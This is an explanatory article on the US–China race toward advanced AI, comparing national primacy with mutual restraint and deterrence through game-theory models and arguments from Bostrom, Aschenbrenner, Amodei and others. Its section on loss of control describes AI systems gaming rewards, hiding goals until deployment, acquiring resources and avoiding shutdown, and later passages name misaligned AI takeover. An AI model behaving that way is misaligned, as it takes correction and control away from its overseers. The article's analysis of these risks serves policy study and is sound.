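# The race to build advanced AI, and whether one country's early dominance would make it safer

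## What an AI race is and what national primacy means

An AI race is a competition in which each party expects large gains from reaching some level of artificial intelligence first and large losses from coming second. The parties may be companies or states, though writers usually have the United States and China in mind. Many researchers fear that such a race makes its participants careless or leads them into war. One proposed remedy is national primacy, a strategy in which one state, alone or at the head of a coalition, secures a dominant lead in AI and sets the terms for everyone else. The main alternatives are mutual restraint, in which the competitors agree to hold back, and deterrence, in which each threatens to stop the others from pulling far ahead.

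### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though writers define it differently. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the editors let each contributor choose a definition. They report that most definitions require human-level performance or better on a broad range of valuable tasks, with some autonomy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature. People who agree about what today's systems can do may therefore still disagree about how close AGI is.

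Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. The word also has a newer, political use. In September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-legal communications. *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, a report by Vietnam's national broadcaster VOV, says the order does not mean that machines have surpassed human intelligence. Trump's claim at the APEC summit in November that the United States is the "world leader in superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026) should be read the same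 way. The debate over an AI race uses the word in its older sense, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence of that kind.

AGI might quickly become superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that write code and run experiments speed up AI research, and the research produces better systems that speed it up further. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop could involve both software and the design and manufacture of chips, and they think AI coding agents arguably mark its early stages. It is not settled whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

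Loss of control is an outcome in which humans can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. The system need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, and a capable system can find ways to earn the reward that its developers didn't intend. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers may discover which goal a system is pursuing only after they have deployed it. And almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and no one can switch it off. The effort to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend is called alignment. How likely alignment is to fail disastrously is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

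A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as enough to achieve "complete world domination". The advantage depends on the gap between rivals. In a hypothetical example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI at capability level 30 overwhelms a rival at level 15, though a lead of one level would never be enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that, against a nuclear power, the leader's AI would have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation, since otherwise the loser could still destroy the winner's cities.

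The three largest American developers all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google completed its Gemini 4 line, while Alibaba in China released Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Meta and SpaceXAI also develop large models in the United States. Many researchers expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. The United States and China lead other countries. VOV, citing Stanford University's AI Index, puts the best American model only about 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, before the summer and autumn releases. The American lead in infrastructure is much wider. The country has 5,427 data centres, at least ten times as many as any other, though this count ignores their size.

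### Three competitions under one word

Companies compete for customers, and this contest now extends beyond the models themselves. Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*, writes that OpenAI is preparing a consumer device, Google reports nearly 100 outside customers for its chips, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, for $12.93 billion. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Demand is growing too. In *The demand for frontier intelligence*, OpenAI's economists found that the average active business user sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to the company's frontier models in late November as in late April. A company can come second in this contest and survive. Apple, for example, fell behind with its own AI plans and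 arranged to build on Google's models instead.

States compete for military and economic strength, and AI is one of many things that contribute to it. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, count five races within this competition between the United States and China alone. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the directions in which Chinese developers compete to both constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy. A state that lags may be poorer or weaker than it could have been, but it can try to catch up. Katzke and Futerman stress that a government can seek this kind of general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

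The competition for a decisive strategic advantage is different because it has a finish line, whereas "there is no GDP race," as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it. Both states and companies could enter it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI when it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to get there before others. The case for racing usually rests on four beliefs: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive advantage, that one's own security depends on who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or is likely to start.

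The three contests overlap because the same models and chips serve all of them, so a state's concerns can hold back a commercial product. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the American government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model's capabilities, before the public launch in July 2026. They add that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their usefulness for cyberattacks. Still, evidence of one contest is poor evidence of another. A price war between Google and OpenAI does not show that anyone is trying to dominate the world, and the argument for national primacy depends mostly on the race for a decisive lead.

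### The security dilemma and two games

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the United States pursued superintelligence only to keep an adversary from getting it first, leaders in China or Russia would see the project as a threat to their nuclear deterrent. They might respond with a project of their own, with espionage, or with a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Reassurance is difficult because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that leaders who expect a disarming strike may attack even if they are wrong.

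How hard it is to escape the dilemma depends on which outcome each side most wants, and there are two standard models of this in game theory. In both tables below, states A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to represent the view of people who favour racing, a view they go on to reject:

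| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each side would gain by breaking the promise. The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains that the common argument "if we don't build it, then they will" has this structure.

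In a trust game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is of this kind, and their numbers are as follows:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is now worth only 2, because the winner still risks war, losing control of its system, and a seizure of power at home. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one occurs depends on how confident each side is that the other will hold back. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A does better to hold back whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11 percent. If mutual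 restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one half. The worse racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust restraint requires, which is why Katzke and Futerman claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

These numbers are assumptions, however, and the most important is the winner's payoff of 2. Someone who expects the winner to escape those dangers and enjoy its dominance would choose a larger number. If it exceeds 10, the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

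### National primacy and an early lead

National primacy would end either game, because a state too far ahead to catch has no competitor to outrun. In its strongest form, the strategy leads to a single security order, in which one authority can stop any other party from building or using dangerous AI. Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for a world with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own rule.

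A state might have primacy in AI for years without policing anyone or creating a single security order, in which case its rivals would presumably keep trying to catch up. "Any other party" also includes non-state actors. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence between great powers, and worries more about individuals and small groups who could use it to make biological or chemical weapons. An American lead over China would do little to stop them unless someone also controlled who could use the technology.

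Early dominance means that the leader secures its position before rivals come close, so it does not need to hurry. A developer two years ahead can spend a year testing its systems and still be a year ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind if it did the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead, wrote that a leader could "cash in" parts of its lead to get safety right. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, similarly argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* for building a lead over China and then using it to put safety first.

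However, a lead only makes caution possible. The leader must also want to use it that way, and Rendall and colleagues question that assumption in Aschenbrenner's argument. If the leader got ahead by rushing, the strategy has only moved the haste to an earlier stage, when systems are weaker and mistakes may do less harm.

Much also depends on who holds the lead. Primacy by one state leaves everyone else, including its allies, relying on that state to behave well. A coalition would divide control among several governments, though a government outside it may see little difference. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman treat his proposal as part of the case for racing. An international body that included China could run a single security order in which no nation had primacy. Some writers have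 proposed an agency to regulate superintelligence, and others an international monopoly on advanced research, similar to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans for atomic energy after the Second World War. One arrangement might also lead to another. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted the United States to get ahead first and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

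### The comparison to make

Showing that early primacy would be dangerous is not enough to rule it out, because every alternative is dangerous too. Under open rivalry, several powers stay near the front and no agreement binds them. Mutual restraint could go as far as a moratorium, which is an agreed or unilateral halt to the development of superintelligence. An agreed moratorium would need verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that others are complying. Under deterrence, states threaten to sabotage or attack any project that would put a rival too far ahead to catch.

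The harms to weigh are accidents, war and tyranny. Accidents include loss of control and lesser failures in systems that developers released too soon. War could begin with a preventive attack, or with a crisis in which each side misjudged how AI had changed the balance of power. Tyranny means unchecked rule by whoever controls the most powerful systems, and it could come from abroad or from within. Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken by a rival among the dangers of a race. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a system that gave their state an advantage abroad would gain a similar advantage over their fellow citizens. A strategy that reduces the risk of foreign domination may therefore make a domestic coup more likely.

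A comparison of the options has to include the likelihood and harm of failure as well as the benefits of success. A bid for primacy might fall short or provoke an attack partway through, and a treaty on mutual restraint might collapse. With those failures included, is the combined risk of accidents, war and tyranny lower when one state gets far ahead early than under continued rivalry, mutual restraint or deterrence?

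## The case for one state or coalition leading early

People who think an early lead would make the world safer rely on an argument with five steps:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever has it first a decisive advantage over those who lack it.
2. Someone will build it, whether or not any particular state chooses to.
3. Competitors cannot rely on one another's promises not to build it.
4. A leader with a wide margin can spend part of that margin on making its systems safe.
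5. The leader can then bar everyone else from dangerous development, which ends the race.

If someone will build superintelligence anyway and promises to abstain won't hold, then abstaining achieves nothing. The only open questions are who builds it first and how carefully. Proponents of an early lead favor one cautious leader that is far enough ahead to take its time.

All five are empirical claims, although the evidence for them is indirect because nobody has built a superintelligence. Together they show only that a leader could end the race. To conclude that a state should try, one must also judge that its dominance would be better than the alternatives and worth the danger of pursuing it. Both judgements depend partly on values, as does the decision about how safe a system must be before the leader goes ahead. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much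 risk of losing control of AI they would accept to avoid living under a foreign dictatorship.

### Bostrom's singleton

The idea that a single authority could end arms races is older than today's AI companies. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) required a singleton both to prevent threats to its own rule and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that no one could stop would all qualify. Even a moral code might qualify, if its followers favoured one another and could detect cheaters, because outsiders would then have a selfish reason to join.

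Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but all end up worse off. Bostrom's first example is arms races, which are costly even if no war follows and which a world of many independent powers may be unable to stop.

Bostrom's note only partly supports national primacy, though. He also wanted a singleton to prevent one state or elite from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He thought a singleton formed beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. But he warned that creating one by force would bring losses and risks while opponents still had significant power, as China and Russia do now.

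Bostrom's greatest worry was a bad singleton. If a state ruins its economy today, competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and technology and ideas may arrive from more successful places. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it in these ways, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. He still thought humanity would more likely than not form a singleton of some kind eventually.

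In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that a single winner was more likely if the transition to superintelligence was fast. If a system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, probably no second project would be at the same stage, whereas over decades several might be. He favoured collaboration and didn't urge any state to win, and he wanted superintelligence developed only for the benefit of all humanity. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argued that if some future technology made mass destruction easy enough, civilisation would probably need much stronger policing and global governance to survive, and he acknowledged that both could be abused.

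### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, proposes a plan for the United States to lead early. His example of what a technological lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time. He expects the advantage to hold even against a nuclear power, since the leader could locate its submarines and build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. The Gulf War is not evidence for this claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

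Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling a few months behind might leave it behind permanently. He compares a ban on superintelligence to an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a side that secretly built some more would have gained little. If both had agreed to keep none, a secret programme could have given the cheater overwhelming superiority. His argument assumes that a state could hide a superintelligence programme long enough to get ahead, and that a head start of months would be decisive.

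He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years. That would let it delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation. He cites the precedent of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries gave up the bomb and received help with civilian nuclear technology, with American military power in the background.

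The deal has the same problem that Aschenbrenner finds in treaties, which is a lack of trust. If no state can be relied on to keep a promise when it would gain so much by breaking it, China has little reason to believe a guarantee from a country that will soon be able to break it with almost no consequences. He could reply that China would have no better option by then, but that would make the offer closer to generous terms of surrender, and China would have good reason to act before it reached that point.

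Aschenbrenner was less sure of the American lead than his plan may suggest. He thought China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, and could steal the algorithms, or even a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories, so much of his programme was about security. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to a course page from Aalborg University, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. Later in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

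### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should lead. They would secure the supply of advanced chips and deny it to their adversaries. They would use the resulting advantage to achieve military superiority, which he called "the stick", and to offer other countries a share in AI's benefits, which he called "the carrot" (quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*). The coalition would extend the benefits to more and more countries that supported its strategy, until its opponents were isolated.

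Amodei's proposal is gentler than Aschenbrenner's in some respects. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that neither man uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", and Amodei's "robust military superiority" could mean something weaker than the ability to disarm a nuclear power. A coalition with that lesser advantage couldn't simply forbid China to develop dangerous AI, so it would have to make giving up the competition attractive. But Amodei's offer is harder for an autocracy to accept in one respect. Aschenbrenner promised to leave autocracies alone, while *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* reads Amodei's strategy as first inducing them to stop competing and then using AI to defeat their censorship.

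In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong. In June he returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which suggests that a nation three years behind in AI might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Under his proposal, coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and help defend each other from hostile AI. They would keep authority over their own affairs, but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the same standards, and ideally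 the whole world would eventually join.

The June essay also addresses the worry that a leader might not use its lead for safety. Amodei wants independent experts to test the most powerful models, and governments to have the authority to block those that pose unacceptable risks (Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. He would coordinate these rules across the coalition so that companies could not gain by moving to a more lenient member country. In September he went further and called for the industry to slow down.

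In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He objects mainly because the coalition would be rushing to build something that nobody yet knows how to control. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both take that danger seriously, but argue that a lead would give the coalition time to learn how. Whether that would be enough time depends on how long the lead is and how hard alignment turns out to be, and neither of them can quantify that difficulty.

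### Whether a dominant power brings peace

Scholars of international relations have debated a similar claim since the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that a world with one great power is unusually peaceful. Major wars often begin because several states could plausibly lead, or because they disagree about who would win. After 1991 the United States was far ahead in economic, military and technological strength. No other state could sensibly plan to defeat it, and the gap was too large to misjudge. Wohlforth also expected this to lower the stakes of rivalry among the remaining major powers, though he didn't claim it would end all conflict.

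The same logic might apply if AI gave one country a comparable lead, but that lead would be harder to see. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so the two sides might disagree about who was ahead and by how much. The peace Wohlforth describes depends on their agreeing about this. The way the leader got ahead also matters. The United States became the only superpower because its rival fell apart, so it didn't have to pull away from a healthy competitor that was watching. The 1990s are therefore better evidence about life under a dominant power than about whether it is safe for a country to become one.

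Nuno Monteiro disputed even the first part in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He argued that a world with one great power has no wars between great powers only because that power has no equal to fight. It can still fight smaller states, and they can fight each other. By his count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. He attributed this partly to the position of states that oppose the dominant power. With no other great power to protect them, they have a strong incentive to acquire nuclear weapons, and the dominant power has a strong incentive to stop them.

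Monteiro's point matters most for the claim that the leader could bar others from dangerous AI development. A government that feared the leader would want advanced AI for the same reason that weak states, in Monteiro's account, want nuclear weapons. Enforcing the ban could then mean repeated attacks on laboratories and data centres, so violence could continue even after the race ended. An overwhelming advantage might make those attacks quick and one-sided, and they might still be preferable to a war between great powers.

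### From a narrow lead to a wide one

The weakest point of the argument is that its proponents explain what a leader could do with a wide margin but say much less about how it would get one. The best American and Chinese models were only a few percent apart in March 2026, so a state that wanted a two-year lead would have to open the gap while its rivals watched.

Suppose a rival thinks the leader will dominate it with probability *q*, and that it would lose *D* if dominated. An attack would prevent this with probability *s*, but the rival would lose *W* whether or not it succeeded. The attack lowers the chance of domination from *q* to *q*(1 − *s*), which reduces the rival's expected loss from domination by *qsD*. Attacking is worthwhile if *qsD* is greater than *W*.

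As the lead grows, *q* rises because domination looks more likely. Eventually *s* falls, because the leader can defend itself better. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Leader's position | *q* | *s* | Expected saving from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08*D* |
| Widening lead | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36*D* |
| Wide lead | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10*D* |

If the rival would lose 0.3*D* in a war, it attacks only while the lead is widening. While the lead is narrow, the rival isn't alarmed enough to attack, and by the time the lead is wide an attack probably won't work. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes early in this period, because rivals will have limited time to disable the leader's computing clusters before it pulls away for good.

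The likelihood of such an attack is uncertain. If war would be worse for the rival than domination, *W* is greater than *D* and the rival never attacks. This may well be China's position, since the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless research. But they also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion had begun. Sabotage or a cyberattack would be far less dangerous for a rival than open war, so it might try one of those first, and the leader in the race would then have to decide how to respond.

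A leader that pauses for six months to make its systems safe may also prolong the dangerous period, when rivals have most reason to attack, by six months. If it hurries instead, it gives up the caution that was supposed to justify its lead. Keeping its progress secret would lower *q*, but Aschenbrenner's deal works only if the rivals know they have lost.

Reducing *D*, the harm that rivals expect from domination, looks more promising, but the timing of the offer matters. Aschenbrenner would make it once victory was clear, when much of the dangerous period might already be over. Amodei would offer a share of the benefits from the start, which should help, although he would also tighten the restrictions on chips. He considers those restrictions a major reason for America's lead, but they may also convince China that the coalition intends to keep it down. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues more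 generally that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world it warns of more likely, because governments respond with the extraordinary measures that their rivals fear.

AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely, though possible, that either the United States or China will hold a decisive lead for long. If neither does, a bid for primacy would leave the two countries closely matched and more hostile than before.

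### If one of the steps fails

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. That doesn't settle whether to try for an early lead, since restraint and deterrence also rest on uncertain assumptions. The consequences of a particular step failing are more informative.

If superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, the leader can't impose rules on a nuclear-armed rival. Coming second is also much less harmful, so there is less reason to race. A leader that wrongly expected a decisive advantage would have taken risks with safety and provoked its rivals for an ordinary technological edge.

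If nobody else was going to build superintelligence soon, the leader creates the danger it meant to prevent. Slowing down would have been safer, at least until someone else began to catch up. And if promises not to build superintelligence turn out to be enforceable, supporters can no longer argue that one country's dominance is necessary. Aschenbrenner calls a healthy lead "perhaps the only" hope, which is plausible only if no treaty could work. Supporters could still prefer American leadership to a treaty with China, but they would have to argue that it is the better option.

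The worst failure would be on safety. The lead might be two years when alignment needs five, or the leader might choose not to use its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A lack of competitors would not make a reckless leader careful, and if that leader lost control of its systems, being first would only have brought the disaster sooner.

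If the leader builds a safe superintelligence but can't stop others from building their own, it still gains valuable time, which it could use to prepare defences or share what it has learned about alignment. The race would continue, though, and stopping others might get harder every year. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A ban would then have to cover small groups as well as states, and enforcing it could require the kind of worldwide surveillance that Bostrom thought might make a singleton permanent.

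Even if all five steps hold, someone has to rule the resulting world. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right. He prefers the United States because he wants different values to coexist and mistakes to be correctable. He also admits that whoever held such power would face a "terrible temptation" to use it against dissent, which applies to an American president as well as a foreign dictator. Amodei would bind the members of his coalition with legal safeguards, but they would have to keep enforcing those safeguards against themselves once they were more powerful than every outside rival.

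## The case for mutual restraint

People who favour mutual restraint often accept much of Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others, trying to build it first is one of the most dangerous things a nuclear power could do, and that every state would be safer if none tried.

### The Manhattan Trap

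Katzke and Futerman call their version of this argument the Manhattan Trap. It starts from two assumptions that anyone who wants the United States to race already makes. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first, a view of international politics known as defensive realism. They don't defend either assumption, but try to show that someone who accepts both shouldn't want to race.

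The first danger is that an American project might provoke a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to hurry. The United States might keep its project secret, but its electricity use, construction and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. If rivals can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

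The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they think a decisive advantage makes it more likely. A system would probably have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead of other countries' AI as well as their armies. Its developers would then have little time to check whether the methods that controlled earlier versions still worked.

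The last danger is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could end democracy at home. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the argument, adds that a crash programme would have to be secret, so the public might not understand what had happened until it was too late to object.

### How much of the argument follows

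The danger of war depends on when China recognizes the advantage that advanced AI would bring. The case for racing requires only that China might recognize it eventually, but China would have to recognize it while there is still something to attack for war to result. A government that puts survival first also has a strong reason not to attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a government might expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike to stay limited, which is possible but doesn't follow from the two assumptions.

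A loss of control would be severe almost by definition, but not necessarily likely. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy could accept both assumptions and still consider the risk small. Katzke and Futerman also concede in a footnote that a leader could pull away gradually, though they expect rivals to intervene or catch up first.

The danger to democracy is hard to reconcile with defensive realism. Citizens have good reason to fear unchecked rulers, but the officials deciding whether to race might gain that power themselves, so they may not see it as a loss.

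One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much the trust needed for restraint depends on the size of these dangers. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would therefore go ahead. To change its decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent, so the United States would need to be more than 90 percent confident that China was complying, compared with 11 percent under the payoffs in their trust game.

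The example leaves out the risks of war and of a seizure of power at home. If including these risks raised the total risk of going ahead to 40 percent, 60 percent confidence would be enough.

### Why safety work needs the ability to stop

A state that solved alignment while racing would directly prevent only one of the five possible catastrophes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, a takeover by misaligned AI. People could still misuse an obedient system or start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could add up to a social collapse, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer governed themselves. Preventing these would take laws, treaties and public debate, which don't automatically speed up when AI development does.

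Racing also hinders technical safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system is no more capable than the developer knows how to handle. Tests for deception or dangerous skills can show that a developer is about to exceed that limit, but they are of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next.

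Safety researchers could learn more from each AI model if its successor came later. Supporters of racing answer that slower AI progress would also mean slower safety progress, because alignment research needs advanced models, both to study and to use as research assistants. This is partly right, since results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, but it is a reason to give researchers good models rather than to build the next ones quickly.

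Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the prisoner's dilemma with which they began:

| Change to the payoffs | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | Race (4 against 3) | Race (2 against 0) |
| Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 | Race (4 against 3) | Race (1 against 0) |
| Racing alone also falls from 4 to 3 | Either (3 against 3) | Race (1 against 0) |
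| Mutual restraint also rises from 3 to 5 | Hold back (5 against 3) | Race (1 against 0) |

Making a two-sided race more dangerous doesn't change either side's best choice. Proponents of mutual restraint get a trust game only by also lowering the winner's prize, because a lead might not be decisive, and raising the value of restraint, because cooperation could make everyone safer. Raising the value of restraint assumes that cooperation works, which is much of what they and their critics disagree about. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. In their view, no rival is that certain to race, and racing makes others more likely to join in.

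Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Aschenbrenner's argument. They see dangers of a Chinese attack and of dictatorship in the United States, and they also find a gap in his account of how a US lead would produce a safety agreement. If threats failed to win China's consent, they argue, the United States would have to disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm.

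### What the parties would agree to do

Sharing safety research is the least demanding form of restraint. No state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think such sharing might succeed even if limits on AI fail, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums as a first step. But sharing wouldn't slow anyone down, so a developer in a hurry could ignore the research it received.

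The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the end of the year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The statement does not specify who would judge whether those conditions were met or how governments would enforce the ban.

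The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The plan is a detailed story about what governments should do, in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the central proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, only delay it until the world is ready.

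The delay would not stop economic growth. In a footnote, the plan projects that the average person's real wealth will rise about 200-fold during the 2030s. One reader who commented on the announcement objected that the plan seems to assume political leaders will adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The same reader asked why a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would leave its AI companies in private hands.

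Scher and colleagues go further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI developers unlikely to solve alignment in time, and they have drafted a treaty that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. Its limits depend on the total number of calculations, known as FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
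| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without either |

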